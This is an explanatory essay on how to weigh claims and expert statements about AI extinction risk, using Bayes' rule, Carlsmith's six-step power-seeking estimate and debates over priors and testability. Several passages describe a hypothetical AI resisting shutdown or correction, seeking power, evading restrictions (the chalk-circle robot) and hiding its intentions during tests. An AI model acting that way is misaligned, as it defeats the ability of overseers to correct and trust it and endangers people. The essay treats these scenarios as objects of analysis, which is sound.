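# How much evidence claims of AI extinction risk need, and how to weigh expert statements about it

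## The claims, the statements and the three questions they raise

AI extinction risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) kills every human. People have worried about losing control of machines for about as long as computers have existed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces the concern to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The best-known expert statement is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center announced it in an *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* of 30 May 2023. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some researchers have since estimated how likely extinction is and how soon it could happen.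 In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Such a warning raises three questions: what to believe about the danger, what to do about it, and whose word to take. People often answer one and assume they have answered the others. For example, a critic might find the evidence thin and conclude that nothing needs doing, while a campaigner might point to a list of famous names and treat the danger as proved.

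### What the warnings claim

Extinction risk is the narrowest of several notions that appear in headlines. Existential risk is wider and covers the chance of either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as lasting disempowerment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this sense in *Existential Risks* (2002), which distinguishes "terminal" risks, which annihilate their targets or cripple them beyond recovery, from "endurable" ones, which may destroy a great deal but leave people able to recover or cope. Congress, however, defined existential risk in *Title 6* of the U.S. Code as only the potential for human extinction. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) also recommend the narrow reading in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, arguing that debates about AI mostly concern extinction. An estimate of "existential risk" may therefore be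 the probability of extinction alone or of the wider set of outcomes.

"Catastrophic risk" is looser still. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the public, defined a major catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population (over 800 million people). Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported on a survey with a threshold between these two, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. Its 272 experts saw a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. Even a catastrophe that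 killed eight million people would leave 99.9% of humanity alive.

Extinction cannot be more probable than existential catastrophe in the wide sense, because every extinction is also an existential catastrophe. It also cannot be more probable than the death of a tenth of humanity. If someone estimates the chance of one of these smaller disasters at one in five, then on that estimate the chance of extinction over the same period is at most one in five, but it could be close to zero. Anyone who argues from the smaller disaster to extinction therefore needs a further argument, and writers on both sides leave it out. Swoboda and colleagues found that Bengio apparently used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms in an article, and they found a similar confusion of terms in remarks by Aidan Gomez, who criticised the focus on existential risk.

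An AI takeover is another distinct outcome. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of one. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth, and no human who wanted to stop them could. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but his definition doesn't require any deaths. A lasting takeover that didn't cause extinction would still be an existential catastrophe in the wide sense.

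An event's probability and timing are separate from what the event is. Hubinger made two claims of very different strength. The first, that AI "could kill all humans", is a claim of possibility. Defending it requires only a sequence of events in which nobody can show that any step is impossible. A large enough asteroid could kill all humans too. The second claim, that the chance is over 10% within ten years, specifies a probability and a deadline, so it needs much more support. It still does not commit Hubinger to calling extinction probable, if "probable" means more likely than not.

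Christiano's claim is closer to "likely soon". He called the risk of takeover within three years high, and "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk for the coming year closer to 10% than 1%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The two figures are easy to misquote but compatible, because he places much of the three-year risk in the later years and the coin flip assumes that nobody slows down. He also told his Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That could be true even if the probability were well under a half, because the remaining probability is divided among many other causes.

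Most of these warnings rest on one account of how the harm would come about, which Swoboda and colleagues set out in steps. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a system, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, so the system may end up with aims they did not intend. Staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping its aim unchanged would help a system achieve almost any aim, so researchers call these instrumental goals. If AI becomes good enough to improve itself, its abilities may quickly and greatly exceed those of humans. When its makers then noticed a problem and tried to shut the system down or change its goals, it would resist and plan better than they could, leaving them permanently unable to control it.

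The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for such a loss of control. The systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must have a propensity to use their capabilities that way, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Experts who find the scenario implausible tend to dispute specific parts of it. Some argue that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In another route to extinction, people use AI to make a pathogen or another weapon of mass destruction, which doesn't require the AI to have unintended aims. An argument against one route doesn't rule out the other.

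### What to believe

How strongly a person believes something, expressed as a probability, is that person's credence. The credence held before a given piece of evidence comes in is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. What moves a reasonable person from one to the other is the likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule ties the three together, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

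posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(H | E) equals P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), and the same equation holds with not-H in place of H. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E).

A smoke alarm going off at night gives a simple example, using invented but not absurd figures. If a household has a fire on one night in about 25 years, the prior odds of a fire on any given night are about 1 to 9,000. The alarm sounds in nine fires out of ten, but steam or burnt toast also sets it off on one in a hundred nights without a fire. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 divided by 0.01, or 90. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 90 to 9,000, or 1 to 100. Even after the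 alarm has raised the odds of a fire this much, the sleeper should be about 99% confident that there isn't one.

More evidence can make a fire more likely than a false alarm. If the bedroom door is hot, and a hot door is 200 times more probable with a fire than with a false alarm, the odds of a fire rise from 1:100 to 2:1. A second alarm wired to sound whenever the first one does would have added no evidence, however loud it was. The prior odds matter as much as the evidence. In a fireworks factory where the prior odds of a fire are 1:90, the first alarm alone raises them to 1:1. Two people who agree on how strong a piece of evidence is can therefore still reach very different conclusions if they start from different prior odds.

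The same formula applies to expert warnings. The evidence is that an expert believes the danger is serious, and its strength depends on how much more likely the expert would be to believe this if the danger were serious than if it were not. If the belief is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the warning should not change anyone's estimate of the danger.

### What to do

At odds of 1 to 100, or a credence of about 1%, the sleeper believes there is no fire but should still get up. Getting up takes perhaps five minutes, so it is worth doing if avoiding a night in a burning house is worth more than 500 minutes of sleep, a little over eight hours. Nearly everyone would give up many times that much sleep to avoid it. More generally, if an action means giving up C to avert a loss of L, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is greater than C/L. Even a very weak belief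 can therefore justify a small precaution against a large enough loss.

A family can leave the house in case there is a fire while still believing, correctly, that it was only burnt toast. Similarly, a person may call for precautions against AI without believing that extinction is likely, and showing that extinction is unlikely does not yet show that the precautions are a mistake.

The example favours precaution, though, because leaving the house takes little effort and works. Flooding the whole building at every alarm would need a probability well above 1% to be justified. Sometimes even a certain disaster gives no reason to act now. Astronomers expect the ageing sun to scorch the Earth, for example, but that calls for no action this year. For AI, people disagree about how burdensome and how effective the available measures would be, and an extinction probability alone doesn't resolve either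 question.

### Whose word to take

Few readers can check for themselves whether a future AI system would resist correction. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examined this problem in general terms in *Experts*. He considered a novice faced with two supposed experts who contradict each other. The novice either has no opinion on their subject or does not trust that opinion enough to judge the experts by it. Goldman defined an expert as someone who has many true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions there, so a reputation for expertise is not enough. He listed five sources of evidence that could justify the novice in trusting one side more: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the two by people qualified to judge them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

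Experts' arguments give a novice limited help, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot check them. The novice can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to answer, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman concedes that this sign is delicate, since a practised debater can also look well informed.

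The natural next step seems to be checking whether other experts agree. Goldman judges such agreement by its likelihood ratio, which depends on whether a further expert would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. A guru's disciples who believe whatever the guru believes add no weight to the guru's opinion, for the same reason that the second alarm added none to the first. Appraisals by what Goldman calls meta-experts include degrees, professional accreditation and work experience as well as direct ratings. These also rest on agreement, because established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and basic facts those authorities accept, so a field that is wrong as a whole can still award excellent credentials.

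Interests are often easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An interest can bias even a sincere judgement, so the difference doesn't require anyone to have lied. Goldman thought a bias shared by an entire discipline was a more serious problem, because a novice then has no unbiased expert to compare with the others. One of his examples was a research community that exaggerates the strength of its findings to improve its funding.

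Goldman thinks track record may be the best of the five sources. His example is a forecast of an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Almost nobody alive in 2000 could have said whether it was correct, but on the day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. If an expert is repeatedly right about things that laypeople can check only later, they can tell that she knows something they do not, without becoming experts themselves.

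A forecast of human extinction is harder to check than a forecast of an eclipse. Nobody would be left to check it if it came true, and survival would be only weak evidence against it. If we take Hubinger's estimate as exactly 10%, humanity has a 90% chance of still being here in ten years, compared with 100% if the risk is zero, so survival has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9. To judge such forecasters by their record, a novice has to look at their predictions about other things.

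## Whether AI extinction is an extraordinary claim

People often answer warnings about AI by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This objection works only if the prior probability of extinction by AI is so low that extinction would remain improbable even given good evidence. People who make the objection seldom explain how low they think the prior is, or why.

### A saying about miracles

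The saying grew out of an argument about religion. In 1740 the Anglican writer Arthur Ashley Sykes conceded that reports of extraordinary facts lose credibility without extraordinary proof, as Deming recounts in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016). Eight years later the philosopher David Hume considered a report that a piece of lead had hung in the air when released. Everybody's experience of falling lead counts against the report, so Hume weighed that experience against experience of how reliable witnesses are. IAI's *Carl Sagan was wrong* quotes his rule that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

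The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace put the idea in terms of probability in 1812. He imagined an urn holding a million balls, one black and the rest white. Suppose a witness who misreports the colour once in a thousand draws says that a ball drawn from the urn was black. In a million draws, this witness would correctly report a black ball about once and would call a white ball black about a thousand times. The report is therefore almost certainly wrong, even though the witness is very reliable.

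The modern wording came from the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who wrote in the 1970s that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof. Truzzi considered a claim extraordinary if it was unexpected, and admitted that what people find unexpected varies with their experience. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the saying famous in 1979, replacing "proof" with "evidence". He was discussing levitation, alien visitors and razor blades that supposedly stay sharp inside pyramids. Deming complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", which left later writers free to apply the word to any idea they disliked.

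### The saying as a rule of probability

A workable definition comes from a philosopher who uses the saying against predictions about AI. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calls a claim extraordinary if its prior probability is low, and takes the saying to mean that such a claim needs strong evidence to become credible. On this definition the saying is a consequence of Bayes' rule, which a little rearranging turns into a statement of how strong the evidence must be:

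likelihood ratio needed = target posterior odds ÷ prior odds

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 raises a prior of 1 in 1,000 (odds of 1 to 999) to odds of 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%. The same evidence raises a prior of 1 in 10 (odds of 1 to 9) to odds of 50 to 9, or about 85%. To make the claim as likely as not, the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of 999 in the first case and 9 in the second.

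Hume's rule is the special case in which the target is even odds. If H is the miracle and E is the report of it, a false report is "more miraculous" than the miracle when P(E and not-H) is smaller than P(E and H). The posterior odds of the miracle, P(E and H) / P(E and not-H), are then above 1.

Evidence can be extraordinarily strong without being unusual in kind. A newspaper report of the winning lottery numbers describes an event with a prior probability of perhaps 1 in 14 million, and readers rightly believe it. Even if the paper prints wrong numbers once in a thousand issues, it would hardly ever print that exact combination by mistake, so the likelihood ratio is in the billions. Deming reads Hume differently and takes extraordinary evidence to mean an extraordinarily large number of observations. But a single reliable report can be enough, and additional reports add little when they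 share a source, as with the second smoke alarm.

Unlike reported lottery results, warnings of doom have often been false. *Critical review of The Precipice*, a response to Toby Ord's book on existential risk, points to the very long history of failed predictions of the end of the world. That history could only contain failures, since nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. But it still shows that such warnings are common in worlds that survive, so a warning alone is weak evidence. The reasons behind a particular warning may be much stronger evidence.

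### Unprecedented, improbable or unpopular

People call a claim extraordinary when nothing like it has happened before, when it is improbable given what we already know, or when most experts reject it. Only improbability enters Bayes' rule. Lack of precedent and expert rejection matter only insofar as they indicate improbability, and sometimes they are poor indicators.

The first pandemic of a new virus has no precedent for that virus, but it is not especially improbable, because other new viruses have caused pandemics and a forecaster can ask how often that happens. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* quotes a complaint about a headline that attributed early concern about the coronavirus to "panic". According to the complaint, a journalist who thought the odds were 10% could have reported a 10% chance of a pandemic that would wreck the global economy.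 Reporting that estimate would not have required overwhelming proof.

The atomic bomb was also unprecedented, and for a time experts doubted the idea. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Within six years physicists had discovered that uranium nuclei split, and that each split releases neutrons able to split further nuclei. A physicist in 1940 had never seen a nuclear explosion but had good reason to take the possibility seriously, because these discoveries about the steps involved had shown it to be much more likely than it had seemed.

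An alien landing is extraordinary in all three senses. The economist Robin Hanson has counted more than 100,000 reported UFO sightings since 1940, about 5% of them hard to explain. He gives substantial weight to the possibility that some involve real devices built by secret groups on Earth or beyond it. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, objects that Hanson rejects the usual explanation, misperception, with almost no argument. If people often misperceive lights in the sky, a world without aliens would also produce thousands of puzzling reports, so the roughly 5,000 we have would be weak evidence of aliens. A spacecraft on a football pitch, filmed by a full stadium of people with phones, would be far better evidence, even though phone cameras are ordinary instruments.

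Deming would call a claim extraordinary only if a mass of evidence supports its exact opposite. By this test, a proposal for a heavier-than-air flying machine was never extraordinary, because the countless stones that had fallen to the ground had no engines or wings. That seems right about aeroplanes, but the test counts too few claims as extraordinary. A proposal for a perpetual-motion machine with a new design would not be extraordinary either, because nobody has tried that exact design, even though physics gives an excellent reason to expect it to fail like the others.

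AI extinction has no precedent, and it is hard to call it contrary to expert opinion when pioneers of the field and heads of leading companies have warned of it. The remaining test is how probable it is given what we already know. The closest parallel to Hume's example of falling lead is that humanity has survived every technology it has invented so far. But none of those technologies could make its own plans, and people disagree about whether this record applies to one that can.

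### The case for a very low prior

In a later post Thorstad (2025), also in *Epistemics*, reduces his case against several claims about the long-term future, including a significant near-term existential risk from AI, to two premises. The claims are not very plausible to begin with, and nobody has offered enough evidence to change that. Combined with his 2024 paper, the argument about AI runs as follows:

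1. The best-known argument for an AI catastrophe requires AI to improve itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.
2. Growth that fast, sustained for that long, is implausible on background knowledge.
3. The published arguments for such growth are too weak to overcome its low prior.
4. The growth therefore deserves low credence, and so does any catastrophe that depends on it.

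Most of Thorstad's argument supports the second premise. Thorstad argues that research gets harder as researchers use up the easy discoveries. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single obstacle can also hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole runs only ten times faster. Chips run into limits of energy and physics. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction. Fast growth also often levels off. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that implied the world's population would become infinite in 2026.

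He examines two philosophers' arguments for the third premise. David Chalmers infers from a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person that greater intelligence brings at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. In Nick Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom assumes that computers had been doubling in capacity with roughly constant research effort, but economists found that the effort behind chip improvements had grown about eighteenfold.

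The first premise is the easiest to resist. Thorstad acknowledges that other writers argue for catastrophe without an intelligence explosion, but he thinks they then have more to prove. Slower progress gives people more time to react, and less powerful systems would be less able to destroy or permanently disempower humanity. He notes that even using every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe, so it isn't enough to show that an AI could steal money or fire missiles.

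Thorstad also has a general reason for starting from a low probability. People can invent many striking futures, such as one in which everybody must listen to Christmas carols for ever. Most of these must be very unlikely, because they exclude one another and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that the carol scenario is far less credible than the claims Thorstad compares it with. The comparison is also weak for extinction, because many different sequences of events could lead to extinction, while the carol scenario is a single detailed future.

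The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues for an even lower prior. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes his view that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is "a profound category error". He reasons that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them to, whereas AI has no such history and is mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control. He concludes that AI will not decide to kill anyone. In the original essay, Andreessen Horowitz's *Why AI Will Save the World*, he also calls the extinction claim untestable.

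If Andreessen were right that the claim is a category error, no amount of evidence could support it. But the instrumental goals in the usual account of the danger don't depend on an evolved will to live, since they would be just as useful for aims that programmers supply. The premise that people control AI also assumes what is in dispute, since the warning is that they may lose that control. Extinction through human misuse of AI wouldn't require the AI to decide anything.

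### The reply from ordinary premises

Some people who expect disaster deny that they are saying anything extraordinary. blake8086 (2023), in *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, derives ruin from five premises that the writer considers hard to refute:

1. AI gets better and never worse.
2. Greater intelligence always helps in the real world.
3. Nobody knows how to make AI share complex human values.
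4. Resources are finite, so an AI acting in the world will compete with people for them.
5. Once an AI is more intelligent than people, they cannot stop it.

On this view, the extreme claim is that AI is safe. The post also argues that optimists picture a few scenarios, perhaps from films, and find each improbable, although AI could fail in a vast number of ways.

Three readers objected in the comments below the post. Jiro pointed out that every rational person thinks their conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so if that made a claim ordinary, no claim would be extraordinary to the person making it. TAG argued that a commercially viable AI must already respond to its users' wishes reasonably well. The premise that nobody can align AI therefore also requires assuming that superintelligence will arrive suddenly, rather than through gradual improvements in both ability and alignment.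 Odd anon, who thinks there are better ways to show that AI risk is an ordinary claim, doubted the premises themselves, because AI may not soon surpass humans even if it keeps improving, and most people find it far from obvious that nobody could stop it.

Jiro's objection shows why calling the premises "ordinary" doesn't settle the question, and the other two objections show where the argument is weakest. Of the five premises, the claim that resources are finite is close to a truism, but the claim that people could never stop a more intelligent AI already contains most of the conclusion. Even if each premise sounds likely, it can be doubtful that all five are true. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 59%. At 70% each, it would be 17%.

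### Chains and routes

The longest published calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The paper divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
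|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways, yet look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than systems that would not | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
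| This grows until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

None of the six steps looks wildly improbable, and five have a probability between 40% and 80%. Multiplying all six probabilities gives only about 5%. Carlsmith called this estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to above 10%. When he used low and high figures for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

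Breaking an argument into a chain of steps can mislead in either direction. Someone reluctant to put any step above 80% will get at most 51% from three steps and 11% from ten, so splitting the argument more finely can make its conclusion look less likely without any new evidence. Carlsmith also warned that people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have come true. For instance, if companies had strong reasons to build such systems and dangerous ones were much easier to build than safe ones, serious failures would be far more likely than they seem today. But using very few steps can hide how many things must happen for the conclusion to be true, and some events do require many. As a check, Carlsmith recast his case in three steps and again got about 5%.

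His total is a lower bound even for the kind of catastrophe he studied, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one story gets the probability of that story alone, and would also need to add the probabilities of the other stories to get the total risk.

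Routes add up in the way that steps multiply down. If there are n independent routes to disaster with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Ten such routes at 1% each give almost 10%, and ten at 5% each give 40%. The remark that the space of failures is vast relies on this arithmetic, which works only if the routes are separate. Suppose an AI could disempower people by hacking, by persuasion or with drones, but must escape human control before doing any of these. If the chance of escape is 2%, the total cannot exceed 2%, even if the AI could then disempower people in a hundred ways. Misuse of AI to build a weapon is a better example of a separate route, since Swoboda and colleagues say it differs from misaligned goals in both its mechanism and what it assumes about the AI's abilities.

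Optimists also add up separate routes to their conclusion. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract the premises behind opinions about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued by three parallel routes that catastrophic risks are manageable. One route rested on the premises that personal AI assistants would block manipulation and that countermeasures have always followed technical breakthroughs. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, reached the opposite conclusion by a single nested argument. He compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine because, in his view, it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more.

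Yampolskiy reverses the chain, treating safety as the outcome that requires many steps. If control had a 99% chance of holding each year, it would have only a 37% chance of holding for a century. Multiplying the steps to disaster assumes that normal life continues unless enough things go wrong, while multiplying the steps to safety assumes that failure comes unless enough things go right for long enough. Neither assumption is neutral, and we cannot choose between them by arithmetic. The choice depends on whether people can recover from failures. Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy really differ on two points, this one and how fast AI will improve. They did not disagree about the current state of the technology or about whether extinction would be acceptable.

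### What has become less extraordinary

The first step in Carlsmith's argument requires AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. In 2021 he gave this a 65% chance of becoming possible by 2070. Part of it has already happened in mathematics. Researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Anthropic reported in October that an internal model had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long a basic logic problem takes to solve. Critics can therefore no longer treat superhuman research ability as the far-fetched part of the argument, although success in mathematics does not guarantee success in politics or business, where nobody can check an answer line by line.

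AI has also begun to take over some of the work of improving AI. Anthropic estimated, from ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. This makes the start of the growth process that Thorstad disputes much easier to believe. It doesn't show that the growth would continue through many orders of magnitude, and his point about bottlenecks still applies. If that 26% of the work took no time and the rest went on as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The share would have to be close to 100% for the speed-up to be enormous.

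If capability results raised the opening step in Carlsmith's table from 65% to certainty, the total would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. If the incentives to build such systems were also certain, the total would reach 9.9%. The remaining doubt is in the later steps, which concern whether the systems would seek power, whether people would fail to correct them and how bad the result would be.

An AI's proof of a famous theorem has little direct bearing on any of that, because it is roughly as probable whether capable AI stays under control or escapes. Its likelihood ratio for escape is therefore close to 1. A system that proves the theorem it was asked to prove has at least followed instructions, which fits TAG's view that useful AI must be responsive. But Carlsmith points out that a system with harmful long-term aims might also behave well until it had a good chance of success. Rapid progress could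 still raise the later probabilities indirectly, by giving people less time to learn from small failures before larger ones arrived.

Carlsmith's table estimates the chance of permanent disempowerment, and extinction requires one more step. He describes peaceful ways in which AI could gain power, such as supplying valuable goods and services, as well as violent ones. If half of all such takeovers killed everyone, a 10% chance of disempowerment would mean a 5% chance of extinction by that route. The mathematical results of 2026 provide no evidence about whether one half is too high or too low.

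## What can count as evidence before the event

The doubtful steps in the argument that AI could cause human extinction concern how powerful AI would behave and whether people could correct it. Engineers usually answer such questions by studying failures. Aviation engineers have long records of accidents to learn from, so they can aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out in *Extinction Risks from AI* that nobody should test the extinction hypothesis directly unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect tests usually require more powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one.

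Safety is hard to demonstrate too. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls it an evidence-of-absence problem, because researchers must show that something will not happen even when users, new conditions or the system itself make it more likely. A system that fails disastrously once in 500 uses still has about a 14% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. A system that can recognise a test might pass all of them and still fail in use.

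### What an informative model would need

If experiments are too dangerous, researchers could try to study the problem in a simplified model. Kovarik and colleagues ask what such a model would have to contain. Their hypothesis takes its name from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The hypothesis is that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. Someone can accept this and still think AI is safe, because no real system may ever be able to pursue a goal that far. The argument for it has four premises:

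1. People will specify their values imperfectly, because it is hard to define "happy" or "alive" in physical terms.
2. A badly specified goal gives a system reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. In the extreme, this disruption kills everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment.
4. Restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful system, because the real world offers many ways around them.

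The example given for the fourth premise is a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade someone to act for it, build a second robot without that instruction, rub out the chalk, or do something its makers had never thought of.

A model can be inaccurate and still be useful for checking an argument, but it must include whatever the argument depends on. Suppose Bob says that Alice's rocket, which points straight at the Moon, will miss because the Moon moves. A model with a stationary Moon cannot show whether he is right. By the same reasoning, Kovarik and colleagues derive one condition from each premise about AI:

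- "Humans" and "harm" cannot be basic building blocks of the model. If the AI simply chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm", the difficulty of specifying values has disappeared.
- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything in the model. Most video games fail here because their scenery is inert.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. A crash in a boat-racing game does not.
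- There must be at least one way around restrictions. For example, the model might contain other agents who respond flexibly, or let the AI copy itself.

The model's designers must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. A rigorous proof would require experts to be able to find the best strategy for each goal and prove that it is best. They can do this for some versions of poker, but poker has no outcome that represents extinction. The real world meets all the other conditions, but nobody can work out the best strategies in it. Because each condition makes a model harder to analyse, Kovarik and colleagues suspect that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger of extinction by AI, even if it is real.

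Kovarik and colleagues do not prove this, and they take no side on the hypothesis itself. If they are right, we would expect no formal proof of danger or of safety, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Critics therefore cannot take the lack of a proof of danger as reassurance, and campaigners cannot take the lack of a proof of safety as a warning. Kovarik and colleagues also suggest splitting the question into smaller ones and studying each in a manageable model. A model too complicated for proofs can still be useful for experiments.

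### Whether the claim predicts anything

The extinction claim may make predictions we can check, even though nobody can test it directly and critics such as Marc Andreessen call it untestable. Astronomers have never seen our sun scorch the Earth, but they have good evidence that it will, because they can test the same theory by observing other stars. We can't observe another humanity, so the evidence about AI has to come from earlier steps in the argument.

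The usual account of the danger makes several such predictions about systems that are too weak to kill everyone:

| Question | If loss of control is a serious danger | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Do badly specified goals cause more trouble as models improve? | Yes, because better models find more loopholes | No, because better models understand what people meant |
| Does cheating learned in one task spread to other behaviour? | Often | Rarely |
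| Do models seek access, money or influence that nobody intended them to have? | Increasingly, and outside artificial tests | Only in contrived tests |
| Do corrections carry over to new situations? | Often not | Usually |
| Do monitors catch harmful behaviour in time? | Less reliably as models improve | Reliably enough |

These are tendencies. A person could expect the worrying answer to every question and still think humanity would recover from the resulting accidents, so even a clear answer to one of these questions may only slightly change the probability of extinction.

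The charge of unfalsifiability has more force when someone treats every result as a bad sign. If a model misbehaves in a test, it is dangerous, and if it behaves well, it may be hiding its intentions. Navaie comes close to this in writing that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. Probability theory doesn't allow both results to raise the same credence. For a hypothesis H and a test result E:

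P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

Our current estimate of the risk is a weighted average of the estimates we would hold after seeing misbehaviour and after seeing good behaviour, so those two cannot both be higher than the current one. If misbehaviour would make us more worried, good behaviour must make us at least a little less worried.

How much a test result should change our estimate of the danger depends on whether a dangerous model could hide its intentions. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of misbehaving in a test if the danger is real and a 30% chance if it is not. Misbehaviour then doubles the odds of danger, and good behaviour multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. If dangerous models usually hid their intentions, the 60% might fall to 33%, and the two ratios would be 1.1 and 0.96. Anyone who thinks models can hide their intentions that well should therefore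 learn very little from either good or bad results.

### Humanity's survival so far

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected to treating humanity's survival so far as evidence that extinction is improbable. They were writing about disasters that could destroy the planet or more, and argued that however frequent such disasters were, anyone able to look back would find that none had happened.

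A simple model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) shows how this could mislead survivors. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability P of happening, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that survivors will find a catastrophe in their past is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this is about 9%. Survivors who took 9% as the true frequency would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

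Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half the evidence. Surviving for a long time is itself more probable if catastrophes are rare. Suppose each generation has a probability p of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with a known probability q. Someone in generation n finds traces of k eruptions. The probability of that exact history is:

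pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

The last factor is the same for every value of p, so it does not affect how they compare. The rest is the formula for a coin that lands heads k times in n tosses, and the best-supported value of p is k/n, the observed frequency. The survivors' record is biased, but the fact that they survived cancels the bias.

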